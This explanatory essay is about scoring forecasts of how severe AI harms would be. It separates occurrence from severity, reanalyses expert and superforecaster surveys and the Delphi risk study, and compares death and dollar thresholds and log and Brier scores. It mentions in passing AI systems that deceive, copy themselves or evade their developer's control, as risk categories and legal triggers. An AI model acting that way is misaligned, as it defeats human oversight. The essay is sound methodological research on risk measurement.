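# Scoring Forecasts of How Severe AI Harms Would Be

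## Likelihood and magnitude are two separate claims

A severity forecast is a prediction of how large a harm will be if it happens, such as how many people a pandemic would kill or how many dollars a cyberattack would cost. Whether the harm will happen at all is a separate forecast. Engineers and insurers have kept the two apart for decades in fields such as nuclear safety and storm damage, but people discussing artificial intelligence (AI) in public mostly don't. The best-known number in that debate is p(doom), a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Some people who quote one mean literal human extinction, as Axios noted in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), while others include the collapse of civilisation. So two people who both say 10% may have very different harms in mind, and two who say 5% and 20% may not disagree at all.

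### The parts of a risk estimate

In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) reduced risk analysis to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it happens? The analyst answers with a list of scenarios, each with a probability and a measure of damage, and they defined risk as the whole list. They preferred to describe risk as "probability and consequence" rather than "probability times consequence", because multiplying can make a rare disaster look the same as a frequent mishap.

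*Notes on Using Property Catastrophe Model Results* (Homer and Li, 2017), a guide for insurance actuaries, gives a toy record of four simulated years that is enough to define every term needed here. Year 1 has one event with a loss of 100, year 2 has none, year 3 has two events with losses of 500 and 300, and year 4 has one with a loss of 100.

| Term | Meaning | In the four-year record |
|---|---|---|
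| Occurrence probability | Chance that at least one event of a stated kind happens within a stated period | 75% a year (three years out of four) |
| Event rate | Expected number of such events per year | 1 (four events in four years) |
| Severity | Size of the harm from one event, in a stated unit | 100, 500, 300 and 100 |
| Conditional severity | Probability distribution of severity, given that an event has happened | 100 with probability 50%, 300 with 25%, 500 with 25% |
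| Exceedance curve | For each size of loss, the chance that a loss at least that large occurs within the period | 75% for a loss of 100, 25% for 300 or 500, zero beyond |

Mean severity in this record is 250, and the event rate is 1 a year, so expected harm is 1 × 250 = 250 a year. That agrees with the direct count, 1,000 in losses over four years. The rule is general:

expected harm per year = event rate × mean severity

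The multiplication is valid as long as the number of events in a year is unrelated to how large each one is. The units are also consistent, since events per year times euros per event gives euros per year, the unit that TU Delft's engineering textbook *Definition of Risk* uses for expected loss. If there are several kinds of event, the analyst adds up their products.

Event rate and occurrence probability are easy to confuse. Confusing them causes little error for rare events over short periods, but a significant error over long ones. If events occur independently at a steady rate of λ per year, the chance of at least one in T years is 1 − e^(−λT). A rate of one event per century therefore gives a 63% chance of at least one event within a century, not 100%.

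The exceedance curve comes from what Kaplan and Garrick called the risk curve. It starts at the chance of any damage at all and falls to zero at the largest possible damage. Under the same assumption of independent arrivals, the chance of at least one loss of size x or more is 1 − e^(−λT·P(X ≥ x)), where X is the severity of one event. This chance depends only on the product of the expected number of events, λT, and the probability that an event is that severe, P(X ≥ x). A 2% chance of a very large loss could therefore come from many events that seldom grow large or from a few that nearly always do, and nobody can tell which from that one point. Homer and Li explain that an actuary who wants to recover event sizes from the curve must first assume something about event counts.

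Expected harm hides even more. Take two invented forecasters of deaths from AI accidents:

- Forecaster A: 0.1 events a year × 1,000 deaths per event = 100 deaths a year
- Forecaster B: 0.001 events a year × 100,000 deaths per event = 100 deaths a year

A and B give the same expected number of deaths but differ on how likely an event is and how many people it would kill. A hospital planner who believes A prepares for a bad week every decade or so, while one who believes B prepares for something that will probably not happen in a lifetime but would overwhelm the hospital if it did. Ten years without an event have a 37% chance under A's rate and a 99% chance under B's, so a quiet decade shifts the odds towards B by a factor of about 2.7. But it is evidence only about the rate and does not test B's figure of 100,000 deaths.

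The same split appears in recent work on AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) bases its estimates for AI-assisted cyberattacks on the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. The product of the first three is the number of successful attacks expected per year, and only the damage term is a claim about severity.

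### What the forecasters of 2022 disagreed about

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the same people answered questions about both likelihood and magnitude. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022, so its forecasts predate ChatGPT. Rose Hadshar, in an account written with the institute, counts 169 participants, including 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who are people with a strong record on short-range questions. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first forecast alone, then debated within groups of their own type. The organisers then merged each superforecaster group with a group of experts for a second debate, after which everyone forecast again. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

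Two of the questions were about AI catastrophe, in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and AI extinction, in which it leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive. These are in effect two points on an exceedance curve. The table shows each group's medians, as reported by Hadshar. The last column is the extinction median divided by the catastrophe median.

| Group and date | Catastrophe | Extinction | Implied extinction, given catastrophe |
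|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, by 2050 | 5% | 1.1% | 22% |
| Superforecasters, by 2050 | 0.73% | 0.03% | 4% |
| AI experts, by 2100 | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Superforecasters, by 2100 | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |

The groups differ almost sixfold on the probability of a catastrophe by 2100. They look close on how bad it would be, with a 25% and an 18% chance that a catastrophe would mean extinction. A reader who saw only the overall extinction forecasts, 3% and 0.38%, would see an eightfold disagreement and could not tell that most of it is about likelihood.

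That reading doesn't hold for 2050, where the implied chance of extinction given catastrophe differs about fivefold between the two groups. It also doesn't hold for risks from all causes together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) gives the median expert's figures as 20% for catastrophe and 6% for extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster's as 9% and 1%. The implied chance of extinction given catastrophe is therefore 30% for experts and 11% for superforecasters, a wider gap than the one over the likelihood of catastrophe.

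The superforecasters gave a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 a 4% chance, almost twice that of an AI catastrophe, but put nuclear extinction at only 0.074%. If we divide the chance of extinction by the chance of catastrophe, as before, their forecasts imply that an AI catastrophe is roughly ten times as likely as a nuclear one to end in extinction.

Each of these quotients is a ratio of medians, which can differ from the median of the forecasters' own ratios. Suppose three forecasters give 4%, 12% and 20% for catastrophe and, in the same order, 3%, 0.6% and 12% for extinction. The medians are 12% and 3%, which gives 25%, the same as for the real experts. But the forecasters' own ratios are 75%, 5% and 60%, so the median ratio is 60% and none of the three is near 25%. The tournament had no question on the chance of extinction given an AI catastrophe, so the last column of the table is a reconstruction.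 It also has a smaller flaw, because a catastrophe in 2098 that ended in extinction in 2103 would count towards the catastrophe question but not the extinction question.

The written arguments give some idea of what people had in mind. Hadshar's summary includes doubts that AI progress would continue without new breakthroughs, which bear on likelihood. It also includes the argument that millions of people live in very remote places and an AI would have little reason to make the effort to kill them. This argument is about severity, and it can be entirely right without changing the 12% forecast for catastrophe.

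Debate did little to close either gap. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, did not materially move either side. Outcomes have not settled the matter either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that accuracy on the questions resolved so far is not correlated with views on long-run risk.

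### Scoring a yes/no forecast

A forecasting question resolves when an observed outcome settles it under rules that the organisers fixed in advance. Once enough questions have resolved, one can check a forecaster's calibration, for example whether about one in ten of the events she gave a 10% chance happened. Calibration alone is a weak test. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that on questions about rare events, a forecaster who just repeats the base rate (how often such events happen in general) comes out better calibrated than one who tries to work out each case.

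Evaluators therefore use scores that depend on each forecast and its outcome. Let p be the forecast probability, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

- Brier score: (p − y)²
- Log score: −ln p if the event happens, −ln(1 − p) if it does not

Lower is better for both. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and its rival Metaculus the log score. Both are proper scoring rules: a forecaster expects the best result by reporting what she believes. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. If she believes the probability is q and reports p, her expected score is

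q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

She can't change the last term, and the squared term is zero only when p = q. For the log score, setting the derivative of the expected score to zero also gives p = q.

Here is how the tournament's two medians for AI catastrophe by 2100 would fare.

| Forecast | Brier, if it happens | Brier, if not | Log, if it happens | Log, if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
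| 12% (AI experts) | 0.774 | 0.014 | 2.12 | 0.13 |
| 2.13% (superforecasters) | 0.958 | 0.0005 | 3.85 | 0.02 |

If the century passes without a catastrophe, the superforecasters win by about 0.014 on the Brier score, which runs from 0 to 1. The margin is very small for a sixfold disagreement because the Brier score depends on absolute differences between probabilities, while the log score depends on relative ones. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) works through this contrast for rare earthquakes. On the Brier score, a forecast of zero has a better expected result than any forecast more than twice the true probability. In the example from *The problem with the Brier score*, the true chance is 1 in 10, and a forecast of zero has a better expected result than a forecast of 1 in 4. On the log score, a forecast of zero receives an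 infinite penalty if the event happens.

Neither behaviour is simply a mistake. Serafini and colleagues lean towards the log score when wrongly calling an outcome impossible could lead to deaths, but they also warn that a few improbable observations can dominate comparisons based on log-likelihoods.

Averaging scores across questions makes skill on rare events even harder to see. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives an example with 50 questions at even odds and 50 about events with a 5% base rate. A forecaster who is perfect on the rare-event questions but knows nothing about the others has an average Brier score of about 0.125, where lower is better. A forecaster who knows nothing about the rare events but is moderately good on the even-odds questions averages about 0.1 and ranks higher.

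A yes/no question tests only one point on the exceedance curve, no matter how it is scored. "More than 10% of humanity dies" resolves yes whether the toll is 11% or 90%.

### Three ways a severity forecast fails to resolve

Most often, the event does not happen before the deadline. The median expert in the tournament gave an 88% chance of reaching 2100 without an AI catastrophe, and the median superforecaster gave about 98%. If there is no catastrophe, only their likelihood forecasts can be scored, because there is no outcome to compare with their severity forecasts. A forecaster still does best to report her conditional severity forecast honestly, since she loses nothing by it if no event occurs. But if she gives the event a 2% chance, her expected reward for careful work on that forecast is a fiftieth of what it would be if the event were certain.

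An event may also happen without anyone measuring its loss or tracing the loss to AI. Murray and colleagues say that data on realised harm directly linked to AI systems is scarce, which makes models like theirs hard to validate. One difficulty is that harm due to AI is the difference between the losses that occurred and those that would have occurred without AI, and only the first can be observed. If criminals use a language model to write their phishing emails and steal $50 million, some of that money would have been stolen anyway. Murray and colleagues handle this by estimating the risk without AI first and then the increase that AI brings. They argue that a prediction of a tenfold increase in damages would be easy to review if yearly totals then stayed flat. That seems right for such a large effect where someone records yearly totals, but a 20% increase could be hard to distinguish from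 ordinary variation.

Worst of all, the event may remove those who would keep score. This does more than lose data, because it turns the incentive around. Suppose a forecaster believes that extinction has probability q and reports p, and that she can collect a score only if people survive. The term for the world in which extinction happens drops out of her expected Brier score, leaving

(1 − q)p²

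This is smallest at p = 0 for any q. The same is true of the log score, even with its infinite penalty for giving zero probability to an event that happens. A forecaster who privately puts extinction at 30% therefore gets the best expected score by reporting 0%. For questions running past 2030, the tournament's organisers instead rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers, which could be checked while people were still alive.

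## Writing a severity claim that could be scored

Even a carefully worded forecast of extinction can't be scored, because nobody would be left to score it. Most of the AI harms that people worry about would leave survivors, but whether they could agree on the size of the loss depends on choices the question writer made before anyone forecast.

### Six choices to make first

1. Choose the unit. People can count deaths, or direct financial losses in the dollars of a fixed year, but not "disruption". If both deaths and dollars matter, it is safer to ask about them separately.

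2. Define the event. The writer has to say whether the loss must come from one incident or may add up over the whole period. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, which rates the incidents in a public database on a five-level scale, covers only single incidents and so leaves out harm that builds up across many of them, such as lost jobs. The Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard of forecasts by language models that the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced, includes questions about cumulative harm instead. Either will do if the forecasters know which one they are answering.

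3. State when a harm counts as AI's doing. Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, a question on a prediction market, requires a direct consequence of the AI's decisions, actions or output, in an incident that would not have happened without AI. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, requires only that a model "materially contribute". Suppose a gang uses AI-written malware to shut down a hospital and patients die. Two forecasters could agree on every fact of that case and still disagree about whether it counts.

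4. Fix the first and last day of the period, and say whether the event or the loss has to fall inside it. Hackers may break in one December and do most of their damage the following spring.

5. Name who measures the loss, and when. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), companies that sign the EU's code of practice for AI must report a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on its severity, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Those reports would help, but a developer who sees its model misbehave often can't see the harm further down the line. A question about large losses probably needs an outside estimate a year or two later, plus a rule for what happens if nobody publishes one.

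6. Ask for the chance of exceeding each of several thresholds, for example $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion. Each answer is a yes/no forecast that one can score, and together they trace part of the exceedance curve. A single best guess of "about $5 billion" leaves out how likely the forecaster thinks $500 billion is.

The last step takes time, which is one reason surveys of busy experts tend to skimp on it. AIRO's designers point out that language models can answer for many thresholds and dates without tiring.

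### What 272 experts were willing to say

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is the largest recent attempt to get severity forecasts for many AI risks at once. It comes close to meeting the sixth step but falls short on several of the others. Saeri, Graham and colleagues recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for a Delphi study, in which people answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise after seeing one another's answers and reasons. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

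The survey covered 24 risks, from toxic content to AI-enabled weapons. Experts rated only the risks within their expertise, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity for the next five years, once assuming that governments and companies carried on as before and once assuming that they took pragmatic, cost-effective precautions.

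An answer in this form contains a rough exceedance curve. Suppose an expert gives 5 points to negligible harm, 15 to minor, 40 to substantial, 30 to severe and 10 to catastrophic. Adding the points from the most severe category down gives a 10% chance of catastrophic harm, a 40% chance of at least severe harm and an 80% chance of at least substantial harm.

The average expert gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if no new precautions were taken. Dangerous capabilities (such as AI systems being able to deceive, design weapons or copy themselves) had the highest estimate at 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0% and the centralisation of power at 18.0%. With pragmatic precautions, the estimates for the first two fell to 12%, and no risk fell below 5%.

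A rubric with ten columns, one for each kind of harm, defines what counts as a catastrophe. MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the study with the University of Queensland, has published the full rubric. Three of the columns are enough to show how it works.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations |
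| Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

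A loss of $50 billion falls in a gap between the "severe" and "catastrophic" levels, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. The catastrophic level first began at $10 billion, but a pilot with six experts showed that this was too low, since some AI-related risks already do more damage than that every year. The team raised the floor to $100 billion and decided against adding a sixth level because it would have made the survey harder to answer. They could have closed the gap without adding a level by extending "severe" up to $100 billion. Two experts who are both certain of a $50 billion loss might give catastrophe probabilities of 0% and 100%, because one rounds down to "severe" and the other rounds up to "catastrophic".

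The rubric also doesn't say whether to add up losses over time. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) described the catastrophic level as "an event", but the experts were asked how likely a given risk was to cause each level of harm over five years, with no mention of a single event. One panelist, writing about discrimination by AI, thought it would be extremely hard to keep the damage below $20 billion a year. A single year of damage at that rate falls into the gap, but five years total $100 billion, which counts as catastrophic.

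The rubric also leaves open whether benefits offset losses. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* quotes a panelist who called the question "severely flawed" for this reason. The panelist argued that if 200 graphic designers earning $50,000 each lost a year's work to AI, the damage would exceed $1 million even if everyone else gained. Their lost pay would be $10 million, which is well inside "substantial". If gains don't offset losses, substantial harm from unemployment is close to certain, and an expert should give the two lowest levels no points. Another expert could reasonably subtract the gains first and give those levels most of the points.

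Each row also treats different kinds of harm as equally severe. A million deaths share a level with a $100 billion loss, which is roughly a thousandth of a year's world output, although the rubric describes that level as "economic collapse". One row up, an authoritarian takeover shares a level with a $100 million loss. Saeri and colleagues concede that authoritarian lock-in might belong closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. They instructed experts to use the highest level that any kind of harm reached, so a risk could be rated "catastrophic" on the basis of any of the ten columns, and experts didn't have to record which one they had in mind. The 21.5% for dangerous capabilities could therefore reflect mostly deaths or hardly any deaths at all.

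The study was meant to rank risks, so it would be unfair to treat it as a failed forecasting tournament. A shared scale may rank risks tolerably well even if its levels are rough. But Saeri and colleagues also compare the 10% figure with what risk regulators would tolerate, and that comparison requires the level to have a definite meaning. They acknowledge that small changes to the rubric could move individual risks across the 10% line.

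### Checking the numbers against each other

Even without an outcome, one can check whether a set of forecasts is coherent, meaning that a single consistent set of beliefs could produce all of them. The simplest check is that reaching a higher threshold can't be more likely than reaching a lower one. Traders on Manifold once gave a 56% chance that an AI disaster would kill at least 10,000 people by a certain date and a 55% chance that it would kill at least 1,000. Those prices were incoherent, though the gap was small and few people had traded on the questions.

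The Delphi figures raise a harder question: how likely is at least one catastrophe from any of the risks? If 18 risks each have a 10% chance and are independent, the answer is

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

Using the published figures for the five most severe risks, and 10% for the other thirteen, raises the chance of at least one catastrophe to about 91%. At the other extreme, every catastrophe might fall within the scenarios in which dangerous capabilities lead to one. The chance of at least one would then be 21.5%, which is the figure for that risk alone and the lowest value consistent with these figures.

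Ordinary assumptions can produce figures near the bottom of the range. Suppose there is a one in four chance that AI turns out to be very dangerous. If it does, each of the 18 risks has a 40% chance of leading to catastrophe, and if it doesn't, none of them does. Each risk then has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is only about 25%, because the catastrophes tend to occur together.

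Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the chance of at least one catastrophe from any AI risk, and they warn against reading their results as evidence that it is high. They expect the risks to be correlated. The categories also overlap. An AI that helps someone make a bioweapon could belong under weapons or under dangerous capabilities, and competition between developers is more a cause of other harms than a harm itself. One extra question about the overall chance would have shown how far above 21.5%, if at all, the panel put it.

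### A second panel, with a lower bar

In mid-2026 another panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), answered questions much closer to the six-step recipe. LEAP is the Forecasting Research Institute's series of surveys of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the ninth wave, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026.

One question was about an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave it a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%, while the public's figure was 35%. Forecasters also said when such an event would come if it came at all. Both experts and superforecasters put half of the chance by 2035 and a quarter by 2031. For the experts, that makes

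0.62 × 0.25 ≈ 16% by 2031

This is approximate because it multiplies two medians. It also assumes that the one-in-four figure for 2031 is conditional on the event happening, as the 2035 figure explicitly is. If the 2031 figure is unconditional, the answer is 25%.

Forecasters in the same wave also answered a question about a much larger harm, an AI catastrophe, which the 2022 tournament defined as one that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. They answered for a world of slow AI progress, where AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and for one of rapid progress, where AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.

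| Median expert's chance of catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No condition | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The middle row, which comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's introduction to AIRO, is a useful check on whether the forecasts are consistent. A forecast with no condition is an average over the ways AI progress might go, so it should lie between the forecasts for the most and least dangerous cases, and it does in all three columns. The Institute also calculated the share of all catastrophic risk that each forecaster attributed to AI. The median expert's share was about two-thirds with rapid progress and 30% with slow progress. Calculating the ratio for each person first avoids the problem with ratios of medians in the 2022 tournament.

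Between the two questions, the median expert's probability for 2050 falls from 62% to 2% while the death toll asked about rises about 16-million-fold, which implies a very heavy tail. But no question used a threshold in between, so we can't tell whether the panel expects events that kill 10,000 or a million people to be common or rare.

### Why the two panels disagree

The two panels' forecasts conflict. The Delphi experts gave at least a 21.5% chance of a catastrophe by late 2030, while LEAP's experts gave about a 16% chance of a major harm event by 2031. LEAP's threshold for deaths is far lower, at 50 instead of a million, and its dollar threshold is the same. On those two measures, any event that met the Delphi threshold would also meet LEAP's, so LEAP's probability should be higher. Reading LEAP's 2031 figure as unconditional would remove the contradiction for a single risk, but the gap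 between the forecasts would still be surprisingly small given how different the death thresholds are.

Some of the disagreement may arise because Saeri and colleagues report means and the Forecasting Research Institute reports medians. If five experts say 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 70%, the mean is 21.4% and the median is 10%. The Delphi experts differed sharply on how many points to give to catastrophe, so a few very worried people could have raised the means considerably. Saeri and colleagues have made their data public, so anyone can calculate the medians to check.

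The wording also differs, because the Delphi rubric, unlike LEAP's question, includes harm to democracy, privacy and civil rights. LEAP asked about an event, but a Delphi expert could add up five years of fraud or lost wages. Some risks are already above $10 billion a year, so an expert who counts this way would be more than halfway to the threshold before considering any new harm.

The experts were also different people answering in different circumstances. Delphi panelists rated only the risks they specialised in, and some had nominated themselves. Saeri and colleagues accept that both may have favoured people who were more concerned about those risks. Of these explanations, the extra kinds of harm and the adding up of losses seem the most likely to matter, because they make more futures count as catastrophic. Putting both wordings to the same people would test this.

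### The price of a death

Any threshold of the form "this many deaths or that many dollars" implies an exchange rate between deaths and dollars. The rates implied by the thresholds in use for AI differ by a factor of 20,000.

| Threshold | People | Dollars | Dollars per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP wave 9 | 50 deaths | $100 billion | $2 billion |
| California's SB 53 | 50 deaths or serious injuries | $1 billion | $20 million |
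| New York's RAISE Act, as first passed | 100 deaths or serious injuries | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Manifold | 100 deaths | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AIRO example | 100,000 deaths | $220 billion | $2.2 million |
| Saeri and colleagues, catastrophic level | 1 million deaths | $100 billion | $100,000 |

US government agencies use a figure somewhat above $10 million per death when they weigh the costs and benefits of safety rules. The figures for Manifold and the two states are close to that.

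The rate affects whether a forecast is mainly about deaths or money. In LEAP's question, the dollar threshold is so high compared with the death threshold that most events would probably qualify by killing 50 people, so the 62% is best read as a forecast of deaths. In the Delphi rubric, a $100 billion loss within five years is much easier to imagine than a million deaths, so newspaper readers who see "21.5% chance of catastrophe" and picture a million dead are probably misreading a forecast that is mainly about financial losses.

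Joining deaths and property damage with "or" is also a choice, because the two could be added together instead. An incident that kills 40 people and destroys $900 million of property falls short of California's threshold on both counts. Manifold's rule counts each death as $10 million and adds it to the damage, so the same incident would total $1.3 billion and pass.

A legal threshold can give a question a precise definition, but it also brings in conditions written for the law's own purposes. Under SB 53, the harm must come from a single incident, and the model must have done one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. Monetary harm must be damage to or loss of property, so the graphic designers' lost wages would not count. Laws also change. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a threshold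 of 100 people, and amendments in 2026 brought its definition into line with California's. Question writers who refer to "the RAISE Act threshold" therefore need to specify which version they mean.

### How the answer box changes the answer

People can give very different numbers for the same event depending on the answer format, even when the event is perfectly worded. Alongside the 2022 tournament, its organisers surveyed members of the public about human extinction. When people answered in percentages, the median was 5%. When others answered in the form "1 in X", with the odds of some rare events as examples, it was about 1 in 15 million. The two medians differ by a factor of about 750,000, far more than any disagreement between experts and superforecasters. Because the format and the examples changed together, it is hard to say how much each contributed.

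Neither answer is clearly what people believe. Many who write 5% may mean only "small", since a percentage box makes anything below 1% awkward to write. But showing people a mundane event with one-in-a-million odds could pull their answers towards absurdly low numbers. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, who helped run the tournament, gives the extinction figures and then immediately cautions that researchers don't know how to elicit such forecasts.

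The Delphi format may itself have influenced the experts' answers. An expert with no idea how bad a risk is might spread the 100 points evenly across the five levels, which puts 20% on catastrophe. Psychologists call this tendency partition dependence. The highest Delphi averages are suspiciously close to 20%, though that doesn't prove it happened here. If it did, splitting the bottom level in two would have lowered every catastrophe figure without any change in what the experts believed.

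Complicated questions can also confuse both respondents and the people reporting the results. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* discusses an earlier LEAP question that asked what percentage of panelists in 2030 would choose "rapid" to describe AI progress. The LEAP team had mistakenly presented the answers as the probability of rapid progress. If a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance of rapid progress so obvious that everyone would recognise it, her best guess for the share of panelists choosing "rapid" may be close to zero. The team corrected the wording but maintained that the main findings stood.

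For small probabilities, it makes sense to ask some forecasters for percentages and others for odds, and to publish both results. If the two groups' answers are far apart, that is a reason not to rely on either.

### One vague claim, rewritten

The claim "AI could enable a devastating cyberattack within the next few years" can't be scored, because almost anything could confirm it and nothing could refute it. A version that could be scored might read as follows.

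The event is a single campaign by one group of attackers that begins between January 1, 2027 and December 31, 2031. It qualifies if investigators from a national cybersecurity agency conclude that an AI system carried out at least one essential step of the intrusion. All the harm from a qualifying campaign counts, not only the part that AI added. Harm is measured in deaths and in direct financial losses in 2026 dollars, with separate thresholds for each. Three analysts, whom the organisers name in advance, publish estimates by the end of 2033, and the organisers use the middle estimate to resolve the questions. If an attack qualifies but the analysts can't produce estimates, the organisers cancel the questions instead of resolving them as "no".

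The forecaster then fills in the chance that at least one such attack reaches each size. These numbers are invented.

| Direct loss of at least | Chance | Deaths of at least | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 40% | 10 | 10% |
| $10 billion | 12% | 100 | 3% |
| $100 billion | 2% | 10,000 | 0.2% |
| $1 trillion | 0.2% | 1 million | 0.01% |

If attacks arrive independently at a steady rate, a 40% chance of at least one attack costing $1 billion or more corresponds to about 0.51 expected attacks of that size. A 12% chance of at least one costing $10 billion or more corresponds to about 0.13. The forecasts in the table therefore also imply a claim about severity alone, that about one in four attacks costing at least $1 billion would reach $10 billion. If the only qualifying attack cost $30 billion and killed 40 people, the first two dollar questions and the first question on deaths would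 resolve "yes", and the other five would resolve "no".

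## Choosing a scoring rule that separates size from frequency

Even a series of yes/no questions doesn't record where between two thresholds a loss fell. A forecaster can say more by giving one probability distribution for the number of events in a period and another for the size of each event. The evaluator then needs a rule that uses the whole record and doesn't let a good forecast of frequency hide a bad forecast of size, or the reverse.

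### The log score splits exactly

Suppose n events happen, with sizes x₁ to xₙ. The probability density a forecaster gave to that record is her probability of n events multiplied by the density she gave to each size. Taking minus the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

log score = −log P(n) − Σ log f(xᵢ)

The first term depends only on her occurrence forecast and the second only on her severity forecast. In a period without events, the sum is empty, so the evaluator scores only the count. If she thinks events tend to be larger in years with more of them, she can let f depend on n, and the score still separates exactly into the two terms.

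In *Using scoring functions to evaluate point process forecasts*, Brehmer, Gneiting and colleagues (2021) prove a more general result for events scattered over time or space, such as earthquakes. Adding any proper score for the count to any proper score for the events given the count gives a proper score for the whole forecast. An evaluator could therefore use different rules for the two parts, but would have to decide how to weight them against each other. The log score avoids this decision because both terms are logarithms of probabilities. *Validation of point process predictions with proper scoring rules* (2021) also recommends the log score whenever every forecast has a known density, since tests based on it tend to be better at detecting real differences.

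Two hypothetical forecasters, A and B, predict losses from AI-enabled cyberattacks. Both count only events that cost more than $100 million and expect them to occur independently at a steady rate. Both also think the sizes of these losses follow a power law, in which the chance that an event costs more than x is (x / $100 million)^(−α).

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Events expected per year | 2 | 1 |
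| Tail exponent α | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Chance that a given event exceeds $10 billion | 0.4% | 4% |
| Chance of at least one loss over $10 billion in ten years | 7.7% | 33% |

B expects half as many events as A but thinks each is ten times as likely to pass $10 billion.

Over three years, five events occur, costing $120 million, $150 million, $210 million, $400 million and $1,600 million. A expected six events and B expected three. If events arrive independently at a constant rate, A's probability of exactly five is e⁻⁶ × 6⁵ / 5! = 16.1%, and B's is e⁻³ × 3⁵ / 5! = 10.1%. The density for event size is αx^(−α−1), where x is the cost in units of $100 million.

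| Log score (lower is better) | A | B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | 1.83 | 2.29 | A leads by 0.47 |
| Severity | 11.16 | 11.11 | B leads by 0.05 |
| Total | 12.99 | 13.41 | A leads by 0.42 |

The scores are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. A lead of 0.47 nats means A's forecast made the observed count e^0.47, or about 1.6, times as probable as B's did. B's lead of 0.05 nats on severity corresponds to a factor of only 1.05.

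Someone who saw only the total scores would prefer A, and might plan around A's 7.7% chance of a loss over $10 billion in ten years. But A leads only because A expected six events and B expected three, and the actual count of five was more likely under A's forecast. The totals barely reflect their tenfold disagreement about the share of events that pass $10 billion. If the planner instead used the better-scoring forecast for each part, A's rate and B's exponent, the ten-year chance would be 55%, higher than either forecaster's own figure.

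B's lead on severity also depends on a single event. With these two exponents, A scores better on losses below about $294 million and B on losses above it. Without the $1.6 billion attack, A would lead on severity by 0.80 nats. If that attack had cost $1.4 billion, A would be slightly ahead.

### Dollars or orders of magnitude

Some forecasters can't supply a density. A simulation, for example, produces a long list of possible losses. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) works from the cumulative distribution F(z), the forecast probability that the loss is at most z:

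CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

Here y is the actual loss, and 1{y ≤ z} equals 1 if y is at most z and 0 otherwise. At each threshold z, the squared term is the Brier score for the question "will the loss be at most z?" The CRPS adds up these Brier scores over all thresholds, so a lower CRPS is better.

The threshold-weighted version lets the evaluator decide which thresholds matter:

twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

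If w is 1 above $1 billion and 0 below, the score ignores how a forecaster distributes probability among smaller losses. If all the weight is on a few thresholds, such as $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion, the score is the sum of the Brier scores for whether the loss exceeds each one. A short exceedance table covering those thresholds is therefore enough to compute it.

Weather agencies use the weighted score to compare forecasting systems on extremes. *Evaluating extreme precipitation forecasts* (Loveday and Hertneky, 2025) applied it to 32 months of American rain forecasts from GraphCast, an AI weather model, and from a high-resolution physical model. When the comparison used neighbourhoods of nearly equal size around each weather station for both models, the physical model was better on extreme rain only at short lead times.

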